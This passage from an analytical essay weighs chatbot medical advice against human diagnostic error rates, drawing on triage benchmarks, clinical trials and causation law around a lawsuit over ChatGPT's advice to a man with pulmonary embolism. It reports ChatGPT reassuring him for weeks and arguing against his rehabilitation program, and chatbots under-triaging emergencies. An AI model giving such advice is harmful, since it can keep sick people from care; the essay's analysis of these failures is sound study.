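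In a later study at the same two Canadian hospitals, researchers looked mainly for patients who came back within seven days and found 13 people harmed by diagnostic errors among 13,495 visits. Applied to the whole United States, that rate gives about 125,000 people harmed each year, compared with 2.6 million based on the earlier study. The later figure is probably too low, because most misdiagnosed patients don't return to the same emergency department. The reviewers calculated that 96 percent of the errors in the Spanish study involved people who hadn't come back. The earlier figure may be too high for ordinary visits, because that study's patients were sicker than most. Neither figure is a sound basis for a precise national total.

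### What emergency doctors object to

Nine emergency medicine organizations protested the day before the review came out. In EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), they argued that an emergency doctor's job is to stabilize patients and find immediate threats to life, often before anyone can know the final diagnosis. A doctor who rules out the dangerous causes of a headache and sends the patient to a specialist has done the job well, even if the specialist later names the cause. On this view, many of the differences in the Swiss study were not errors. Another Swiss study, from September 2026, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, measures "discrepancies" instead of errors because errors are harder to define.

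This is a good objection to calling every changed diagnosis a mistake, but it is weaker against the miss rates for particular diseases, because emergency doctors are supposed to find threats like strokes and embolisms.

The organizations also objected to the use of foreign hospitals, writing that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine when its study took place and that Switzerland still had none. The two sides describe the Canadian staff differently. EMRA points out that fully qualified senior doctors were the main providers for fewer than half the patients, while Newman-Toker and colleagues count about 92 percent of the clinicians in the Canadian and Swiss studies as formally trained in emergency medicine.

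Some criticism came from people who study diagnostic error. Singh told the agency that a draft of the review was "full of 'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking", though he considers diagnostic errors a serious problem. Mark Graber, who founded a society for improving diagnosis and reviewed the draft, thought it was honest about how few good studies exist. Jeremiah Schuur, an expert in patient safety, told ACEP Now that the review failed "the sniff test" because it implied that a doctor misses one diagnosis every shift, which didn't match his experience. But experience is a poor guide here, because doctors often never learn what happened to the misdiagnosed patients they sent home.

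### Hindsight and disagreement between reviewers

People who judge whether a doctor made an error usually know what happened to the patient. In 1991 Robert Caplan and two colleagues gave 112 anesthesiologists descriptions of 21 real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. People who read Winters's conversations with ChatGPT today also know about the clots, so a message about dizziness that might have looked unremarkable in June 2025 now looks like a warning.

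Reviewers with the same information also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 in the Swiss study behind the 5.7 percent figure and 0.63 in the English study of family doctors, which was higher than in most comparable research.

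Reviewers disagree more when they have to judge whether better care would have saved someone. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked 14 doctors to review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated almost 23 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but they often disagreed about which ones. After adjusting for that disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived at least three more months with their minds intact if they had received better care. Both figures describe the same deaths, so a national total can change greatly depending on how the question is worded.

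Comparing the death rates of diagnosed and misdiagnosed patients avoids these judgments but can understate the harm of a missed diagnosis. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a 2025 study of Americans on Medicare, researchers treated an earlier emergency visit as a sign of a possible missed diagnosis. Across all the conditions studied, 15.7 percent of patients with such a visit died within 30 days, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Possible misses also went with a higher death rate for embolism. But among patients with spontaneous bleeding inside the skull, 31.5 percent of those with a possible miss died, compared with 37.5 percent of the others. The missed diagnosis is very unlikely to have protected them. The worst hemorrhages are easy to recognize, so doctors tend to miss the milder ones. The same bias could hide some of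 the harm from missing other diseases.

### False alarms, second visits and negligence

A chatbot that sent every dizzy user to hospital would miss no diagnoses, but most of those users wouldn't need to go. Doctors already test many people who turn out not to have a pulmonary embolism. They find one for every 10 to 20 patients they suspect, according to *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*. The scans expose patients to radiation, and the drugs that treat clots can cause dangerous bleeding. *Time to diagnostic certainty for saddle pulmonary embolism in hospitalized patients* notes that some very small clots may be better left untreated. The national estimate of 795,000 serious harms leaves out people hurt by unnecessary tests and treatment, so it can't show whether doctors should test more people.

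False alarms vary by disease as much as misses do. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that about 10 percent of patients whom emergency doctors diagnosed with an ordinary stroke had something else. For a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that leaves little trace, the figure was 49 percent. A fair test of a chatbot against doctors would have to report both misses and false alarms, because a chatbot or a doctor could miss fewer cases by diagnosing the disease more often.

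Miss rates also usually describe a first assessment, and patients are often assessed again. In one study that Kwok and colleagues reviewed, embolism patients whose first diagnosis was correct received it 2.5 days after their symptoms began, while those who were first misdiagnosed waited 10 days for the correct diagnosis. A delay of 10 days and a delay of a few hours both count as one miss. Hospital admission provides another, imperfect check. In a Swiss study of patients with vague symptoms, ward doctors corrected 9 percent of the emergency department's diagnoses and changed another 4 percent from right to wrong.

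Winters consulted ChatGPT repeatedly for more than five weeks, as his symptoms worsened until he had to crawl to the bathroom. A fair human comparison would be a doctor who heard from the same patient throughout that time. The emergency crew saw him once, on 8 June, before his symptoms were at their worst. If 27.5 percent of embolism patients get a wrong diagnosis on their first visit, the share still undiagnosed after several visits and a clear decline in health should be much lower.

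A miss rate doesn't show how many of the misses were careless. Newman-Toker and colleagues use a definition of diagnostic error that doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. Spinal abscess has the highest miss rate in their review, but it isn't so hard to diagnose that missing it is usually excusable. Of the 66 veterans whose abscesses clinicians missed, 57 had an unexplained fever and 54 had worsening or disabling signs of nerve damage. In 60 of the 66 cases, clinicians had failed to ask about such warning signs, look for them or respond to them properly. A competent doctor might not think of an abscess, because it is rare, but would still want to know why someone with back pain and a fever was losing the use of their legs.

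## How AI advice compares when humans take the same test

Clinicians missed 56 percent of spinal abscesses in one group of American veterans, but nobody asked a chatbot about those patients, so the figure can't show whether a chatbot would have done better. Nearly every estimate of diagnostic error in practice has this limitation. Researchers have to give people and AI the same cases to compare their advice, but several of the best-known studies of medical chatbots don't test any doctors.

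### What a fair comparison needs

Humans and the AI should get the same cases, the same information about each case, and the same tools. If their tools differ, the researchers should say what each could use. The researchers should also count errors over the same group and define errors the same way for both, ideally with graders who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote the answer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report how they recruited people for the human version of a test, how many took it, the participants' qualifications and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human test. Many researchers report much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 tests for AI models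 that handle images as well as text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

Identical conditions can make a comparison less realistic. A doctor who has to judge a patient from a paragraph of text can't take a pulse or ask a question, whereas a chatbot normally works from text. If both get only the paragraph, the test measures which one reasons better from written information, but that one may not take better care of the patient. To use the realistic-alternative baseline, researchers would instead have some people use a chatbot and others do whatever they would have done without one, then compare how the two groups fare.

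### Doctors who never took the test

One comparison reported in the press fails most of these conditions. According to Penn State's press release *Calling Doctor GPT*, AI error rates on health questions exceeded 20 percent, "roughly double the error rate of human physicians". ICT Health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* (2026) repeated the claim. Neither gives a source for the physicians' rate.

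The AI figure comes from a university competition in autumn 2024, which Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* Thirty-four students and staff put real or invented health questions to one of four models and submitted 212 answers. No physician answered the same questions, but nine physicians rated the submitted answers, one physician per answer, and 76.2 percent of the answers scored at least 3 for validity on a scale from 0 to 5.

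The entrants chose what to ask and what to submit. They could win $1,000 for the best answer and another $1,000 for the most harmful one, so their entries could make chatbots look either better or worse than they are in ordinary use. About two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6 percent of its 26 answers rated valid, although Mingole and colleagues describe it as wrong in about one case in five. Newer models have replaced all four chatbots.

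Whether AI looks better or worse than doctors also depends on which human error rate is used. An AI error rate of 24 percent is about four times the 5.7 percent of emergency visits that involve a diagnostic error, but slightly lower than the 27.5 percent of embolism patients whom emergency doctors initially misdiagnose. Neither human figure measures how doctors would have answered the 212 questions.

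### Doctors and models on the same consultations

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave doctors and AI models the same cases. At Stanford Health Care, a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a written question to a specialist. The researchers chose 100 of these consultations from 2023 and 2024, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details that might identify the patients.

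Eight AI models then proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians removed duplicates and implausible suggestions, which left 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option on a nine-point scale by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. The researchers counted errors of both omission and commission, and classed an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

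In the first version, from December 2025, the researchers tested 31 models and had ten physicians answer 30 of the cases. The best model beat the physicians on safety by 9.7 percentage points, and the weakest did worse than the physicians. The models made between about 12 and 40 severe errors per 100 cases. Advising nothing would have produced 29, so following the weakest models would have been more dangerous than getting no advice. Omissions made up 76.6 percent of the severe errors.

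The latest version, from mid-2026, covers 45 models and four medical tools that look up articles or guidelines before answering. The 20 notable recent models and the four tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for advising nothing. The medical tools had the lowest rates. AMBOSS, which sells one of them, says its product had the 2.9 percent rate. Every model scored worse when the researchers added details that shouldn't have changed the advice.

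To score a whole plan, Wu and colleagues combine two shares. Precision, *P*, is the share of the plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall, *R*, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times as much. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a patient needs three things, and omitting them would do severe, moderate and mild harm respectively. A plan that omits only the moderate one has a recall of 25/33, or 76 percent, while a plan that omits only the severe one has a recall of 9/33, or 27 percent. Each plan leaves out one item, but if neither recommends anything inappropriate, the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.43.

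The latest version also has a much better human comparison. In April 2026, 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine or emergency medicine each wrote plans for six cases. They did two with ordinary references and no AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers gave them nearly the same instructions as the models and graded all the plans the same way. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. When physicians used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or GPT-5.4's.

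This is good evidence that a strong model can match or beat a generalist at writing a plan from a colleague's summary. But the scoring rewards completeness, which favors a model that can list 15 sensible actions in seconds. The AI grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, and a doctor who didn't write "come back if this gets worse" might well have said it to the patient. AI models also drafted the list of options, so a doctor might have gotten no credit for a good idea that none of the models proposed.

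The error rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, so they are not injury rates. The cases were also written by doctors who had already decided what information mattered, whereas Winters had nobody to summarize his symptoms for him. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models tested on NOHARM. Phull works for a company with a competing product, and newer models have since replaced both of those listed here.

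### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it advised less urgent care than patients needed in 52 percent of emergencies. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 variations, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and in some where the patient's breathing was close to failing, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

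Some variations added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a different recommendation by about 12 (plausible range roughly 4 to 37), and most changes were toward less urgent care. The researchers also found that messages directing suicidal users to crisis services appeared less often when the user described a specific method.

According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians used medical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency for each vignette, and the researchers compared ChatGPT Health's answers with theirs. No other doctors assessed the vignettes, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes. Under the professional baseline, missing 52 percent of these emergencies would be alarming if ordinary doctors missed 5 percent, and much less so if they missed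 40 percent.

The 52 percent also comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, the unambiguous emergencies. Two were about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, and the figure represents 33 of 64 responses. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give this breakdown in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and argue that the exam format affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department. It could not ask questions and had to use only the information in the message.

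Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models from other products on cases of their own. For one asthma case, they ran each model 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without them. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models got all 25 right both ways. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera concluded from this experiment that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability.

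The latest version withdraws that general conclusion, because a second experiment gave a different result. The researchers ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged on the four emergencies |
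|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did worse on emergencies when they could answer freely, but the extra mistakes were mild. Every free-text answer that missed an emergency was graded one category lower, as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two AI graders had to reduce each answer to one letter and ignore conditional advice, so they often chose C, the 24-to-48-hour category.

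A physician who didn't know the graders' decisions reviewed 24 answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify, and rated 20 of the 23 usable ones as safe. The physician's own view of the right urgency matched the official answer in only six of 15 disputed cases. One reviewer isn't enough to overturn an answer key, but part of the measured error reflects disagreement between doctors. The physician didn't think the patients in the two asthma vignettes needed to go straight to an emergency department, and those vignettes accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses.

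These results don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because it wasn't available in Australia. They also used only the basic version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed just one of the four emergencies in the basic versions, but that probably overstates how well it performs, because on the asthma case without measurements it got the basic version right and the other 15 variations wrong.

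### When clinicians disagree about the answer

Doctors who write an answer key get every question right by definition, but giving the same cases to other clinicians shows how much of a chatbot's error rate might come from disagreement over the key. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to assign one of four levels of urgency to cases from a set of 112 psychiatric vignettes. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed only 63 percent of the time.

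In March 2026 the researchers tested 15 chatbots, ranging from the old GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent. The rate was 8.1 percent when counting only cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians considered emergencies. The clinicians read summaries while the chatbots read long first-person messages, so even here they didn't take quite the same test.

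The chatbots missed few emergencies but raised many false alarms. In 763 of their 786 mistakes, they recommended care that was too urgent. When a patient needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 20 percent of the time. ChatGPT Health chose the right level in only 35 percent of nonurgent cases.

### Results from late 2026

More recent tests show large differences between models. A November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared 150 responses from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 13.3 percent. Among each model's 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8, 16 and 22 percent, respectively. All three models are a generation behind the best ones.

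Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests newer systems. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8. These differences were too small to rank the four reliably. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored −116.6, which is worse than the score for sending every patient for urgent care. The developers had earlier found that their old answer key disagreed with the reference in 37 of 142 cases, so they wrote new rules and had reviewers check them blind.

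Both tests mainly compare models with one another. They are useful to someone who favors the best-available-system baseline, because they show that a company using a weak model could have chosen a much safer one. They don't show whether the best of these models beats a doctor. The study of 101 physicians is more useful for that, even though the GPT-5.4 model it tested is now out of date.

### People with a chatbot and people without one

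For many people, the realistic alternative to AI advice is another website. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's non-emergency health service. Both chatbots identified all five emergencies, including a pulmonary embolism. The NHS checker identified four and offered the fifth patient a call with a nurse. Five cases prove very little, however, because a chatbot that missed 45 percent of emergencies would still identify all five about one time in 20.

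The researchers typed in the symptoms themselves, which patients may do less well. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with 1,298 people. They gave each participant a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Bean's team randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot and others to rely on their usual sources, such as a search engine or their own judgment, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models that newer ones have replaced.

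When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was no better than people without a chatbot. Participants often didn't know what information the models needed, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Many replies mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

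Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, reports the researchers' conclusion that none of the models was ready for direct patient care. Comparing the chatbots with professionals supports that conclusion better than comparing them with what people would realistically use instead. Participants with chatbots made poor decisions, but so did those without them, and the study gives no reason to think taking the chatbots away would have helped. The results also give little support to companies that claim their chatbots improve on a search engine.

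Under the professional baseline, users' omissions don't excuse a chatbot's bad advice, because a competent doctor would ask for the missing information. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a family physicians' commentary, argues that chatbots need to get much better at drawing out information that patients don't realize is relevant. The models Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested asked at least one direct question in 37 percent of their free-text answers, so newer models do some of this. The Oxford experiment probably understates how useful such questions could be, because participants were acting out a written scenario and couldn't check their own bodies to answer questions about anything it didn't mention.

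### Trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on real visits rather than written plans or role-plays, which don't show what happens to patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before continuing but don't have to follow it.

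In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o. Physicians who reviewed a sample of records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about 35 percent of visits without the tool had such an error, compared with 29 percent of visits with it. In England, reviewers found missed diagnostic opportunities in 4.3 percent of family doctors' consultations. The clinical officers in the 2025 study have less training than English family doctors, but the gap is so large that the study probably also defined error more broadly.

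Fewer errors didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a more rigorous trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool again ran on GPT-4o. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

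Treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others, epocrates reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. But reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used AI found that its users kept more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and wrote better treatment plans. Experts judged more than 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool.

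With so few failures, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation puts the plausible effect of AI between about 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more failures per 100 patients. The true range is wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The tool might have prevented a fifth of treatment failures, or caused some. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of catching a slow disease. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public that AI Consult led her to notice a baby's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child like that might have seemed well 14 days later even if nobody had found the defect.

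Both Penda studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, so they don't show how a patient alone with a chatbot would fare. GPT-4o is too outdated to show what AI can do now, but Winters was using it in the summer of 2025, while the trial was under way. In Nairobi, a clinical officer who could examine the patient read its suggestions and decided which to follow, whereas Winters, in Florida, read them himself and had already stopped trusting his doctors.

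## Whether a human would have prevented the harm

Winters nearly died, but even if ChatGPT's advice was terrible, he has to show that it caused the harm. He can't win damages for the embolism unless better advice would probably have prevented it, or at least the worst of it. If a doctor would also have missed the illness, OpenAI can argue that its chatbot made no difference.

### Careless, but not the cause

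The usual illustration is an English case, *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969). Three night watchmen started vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital's casualty department. The doctor on duty, who was unwell himself, didn't see them but told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men died of arsenic poisoning. His widow showed that the hospital had been careless, but she lost because the judge concluded that even if the hospital had admitted her husband, staff couldn't have given him an antidote in time to save him, as the Law Gazette explains.

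The judge was applying the but-for test of causation, under which wrongdoing counts as a cause of an injury only if the person would probably have escaped the injury without it. The widow's defeat doesn't mean the doctor behaved acceptably. A hospital that sends vomiting patients home unseen will sooner or later send home one it could have saved, so a regulator should worry about the practice even though it made no difference to this man.

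In each of his first five claims, Winters alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in his injury, which is California's test for causation. This test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Leaving that sentence out may be a legal error. In *Soule*, the car case that limited the consumer-expectation test, General Motors argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design, and the California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on that point.

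The two tests differ when independent causes act at the same time and each would have caused the harm on its own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither arsonist can avoid liability by blaming the other. Winters might compare ChatGPT and the emergency crew to the two fires, since both reassured him, but the crew's reassurance alone probably wouldn't have kept him at home for five weeks. The crew saw him once, on 8 June, and two days later he was crawling to the bathroom.

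Winters also has to show that causation is more likely than not. When the probabilities are evenly balanced, a California judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

### From better advice to a treated clot

Suppose small clots were already causing the dizziness in June. Better advice would have saved Winters if he had then gone to a doctor, the doctor had found the clots, and treatment had averted the crisis. The probability of all this is

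*P* = *s* × *d* × *t*

where *s* is the chance that he would have sought care, *d* the chance that a doctor he saw would have found the clots, and *t* the chance that treatment would then have worked. The values of *s* and *t* below are invented for illustration. The values of *d* come from the finding that doctors initially misdiagnose 27.5 percent of embolism patients in emergency departments and 53.6 percent on hospital wards.

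| Assumption about the diagnosis | *s* | *d* | *t* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit, emergency department rate | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| One visit, hospital ward rate | 0.8 | 0.464 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Two independent visits, emergency department rate | 0.8 | 0.924 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

With two independent visits, the probability that both doctors miss the clots is 0.275 × 0.275, or about 0.076.

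Winters would narrowly win in the first row and lose in the second, although the facts about him and ChatGPT are the same in both. With these values of *s* and *t*, the claim succeeds only if doctors miss fewer than about 31 percent of embolisms. Maughan and colleagues' estimate of 12 to 36 percent includes that threshold, so the outcome could depend on which expert the jury believes.

The ward rate fits Winters badly because he wasn't in hospital. The emergency rate is closer, but it covers patients with more typical symptoms than dizziness. Two visits seem realistic for someone who got steadily worse, but they wouldn't have been independent, because whatever misled one doctor, such as his long history of unexplained complaints, might have misled the next. If the second doctor caught only 40 percent of the clots that the first one missed, *P* would fall from 0.67 to 0.60.

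The value of *t* is easy to get wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 untreated patients with small clots would have a crisis, and treatment reduces the number to 2. Then 98 percent of treated patients avoid a crisis, but most of them would have avoided it anyway. Once the harm has happened, we should ignore the people who would never have suffered it. Winters did have a crisis, and treatment prevents 18 of every 20 crises, so the right figure for Winters is 90 percent. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, makes the same point about patients who die after a late diagnosis.

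The value of *s* depends on what replaces ChatGPT's advice, and therefore on the baseline. A competent professional would have told a man too dizzy to walk to call 911, and the safest available system would probably have said much the same. Without the chatbot, Winters would have had medical websites, his church and his wife, and *s* might be only 0.5. That would reduce *P* to 0.33 even with the emergency department's detection rate. Negligence law normally replaces careless conduct with careful conduct. This favors Winters, because he would have been more likely to see a doctor if the adviser he trusted had told him to.

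There is some evidence that he would have listened. He kept asking ChatGPT whether it was sure he didn't need professional help, which suggests that he was undecided. When it argued against the rehabilitation program after the embolism, he replied that his wife "is going to make me go", according to Tech Justice Law. But earlier doctors had dismissed his symptoms, the emergency crew had called him stable, and he was already resisting people at his church. Patients do lose cases on this question. In *Gregory v Pembrokeshire Health Authority* (1989), a patient sued over information that doctors had failed to give her, and an English court rejected the claim because she would have followed her consultant's advice anyway.

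### Proving the result without the route

Multiplying three chances leaves out other ways a visit could have helped. A doctor who missed the clots might still have told Winters to get out of the recliner, or to come straight back if he felt worse.

The English Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Schembri v Marshall* (2020). Doreen Marshall, who had survived a pulmonary embolism six years earlier, saw her family doctor one afternoon in 2014 with chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor told her she had probably strained a muscle, and the next morning she died of another embolism. He admitted he should have sent her to hospital, but argued that she would have died there too.

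The trial judge couldn't find that any one treatment would probably have saved her. Heparin, which stops clots from growing, would not have been enough by itself. Doctors might have had no reason to give her a riskier clot-dissolving drug before she collapsed, and after that she might not have survived. The judge still found that she would probably have lived, because embolism patients who reach hospital in a stable condition rarely die. In an Italian study of 1,716 patients, 1.4 percent of those who were stable died. The Court of Appeal upheld her husband's £260,000 award, agreeing that he didn't have to prove exactly how she would have survived.

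California courts allow a similar inference. If ordinary experience suggests that an act will produce a certain result, and the result follows, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. But both sides in *Schembri* agreed that the hospital would have diagnosed the embolism, so *d* was 1. For Winters, the diagnosis is the most doubtful step. The trial judge also said he would have decided for the doctor if Marshall's chances in hospital had been only slightly better than even. A result of 0.52 from multiplying two guesses by a disputed miss rate would be a very weak basis for a verdict.

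### When the next step would have been careless too

OpenAI might argue that one good reply in early June would have changed nothing, because ChatGPT would have talked Winters out of seeing a doctor the next day. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997).

Patrick Bolitho was two years old and in hospital with croup. Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, describes how he twice turned white and struggled to breathe early one afternoon. A nurse called the senior doctor both times, but no doctor came. Half an hour after the second episode, his breathing and heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. Only a breathing tube inserted beforehand would have prevented this. The doctor testified that she wouldn't have inserted one even if she had come, and the judge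 believed her.

On a simple but-for test, her absence made no difference. The House of Lords also asked whether failing to insert the tube would itself have been negligent. If so, the hospital would have been liable, because a defendant can't excuse one careless act by pointing to another that it would have committed next. Lord Justice Hobhouse had explained in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996) that patients can succeed by proving that continued proper care would have prevented the injury. The Bolitho family still lost. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, but three disagreed, and the judge couldn't dismiss their view as illogical because the procedure has its own risks.

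Under the English rule, at least, OpenAI therefore couldn't defend a bad reply by predicting that ChatGPT would have given more bad replies. Spencer, a barrister, thought the law should go further. He argued that if the doctor had come, she might have noticed something that changed her mind, and that it was her own fault nobody would ever know. He proposed that courts settle such unknowns in the patient's favor. In Winters's case, nobody knows what a blood test in June would have shown. Under Spencer's proposal, if ChatGPT wrongly kept him from having one, the court would assume that the test would have pointed to a clot.

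It is less clear whether OpenAI could rely on somebody else's carelessness. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a family doctor was late in sending a child to hospital, and the hospital then carelessly delayed her diagnosis and treatment. The trial judge held that the family doctor hadn't caused her permanent injuries. The Court of Appeal disagreed, with one judge dissenting, as Mackenzie reports in *clinical negligence*. The headnote in Medical Law Reports' *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011) refers to a presumption that the hospital would have treated her correctly if she had arrived earlier. According to ICLR's *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), one disputed question was whether a defendant can rebut that presumption. Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, thought that a doctor who fails to refer a patient shouldn't escape liability even by proving that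 the hospital would have been negligent.

Without this rule, the family doctor could avoid liability by blaming a hospital for mistakes it never had the chance to make, and the patient couldn't sue the hospital for them. Critics object that damages are supposed to put people where they would have been without the wrong. If the real hospital would have missed the illness, the patient gets compensation for losing care that nobody would have provided. Lord Neuberger's baseline is competent care, while his critics use the care the patient would realistically have received.

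Under Lord Neuberger's approach, only excusable misses count against Winters. Suppose emergency doctors miss 275 of every 1,000 embolisms, and 125 of those misses are careless. A competent doctor would have caught those 125, so *d* rises from 0.725 to 0.85 and *P* from 0.52 to 0.61. Even with the ward rate, *P* would rise from 0.33 to 0.53 if half the misses were careless. Both shares of careless misses are invented, because ordinary miss rates don't separate careless mistakes from reasonable ones.

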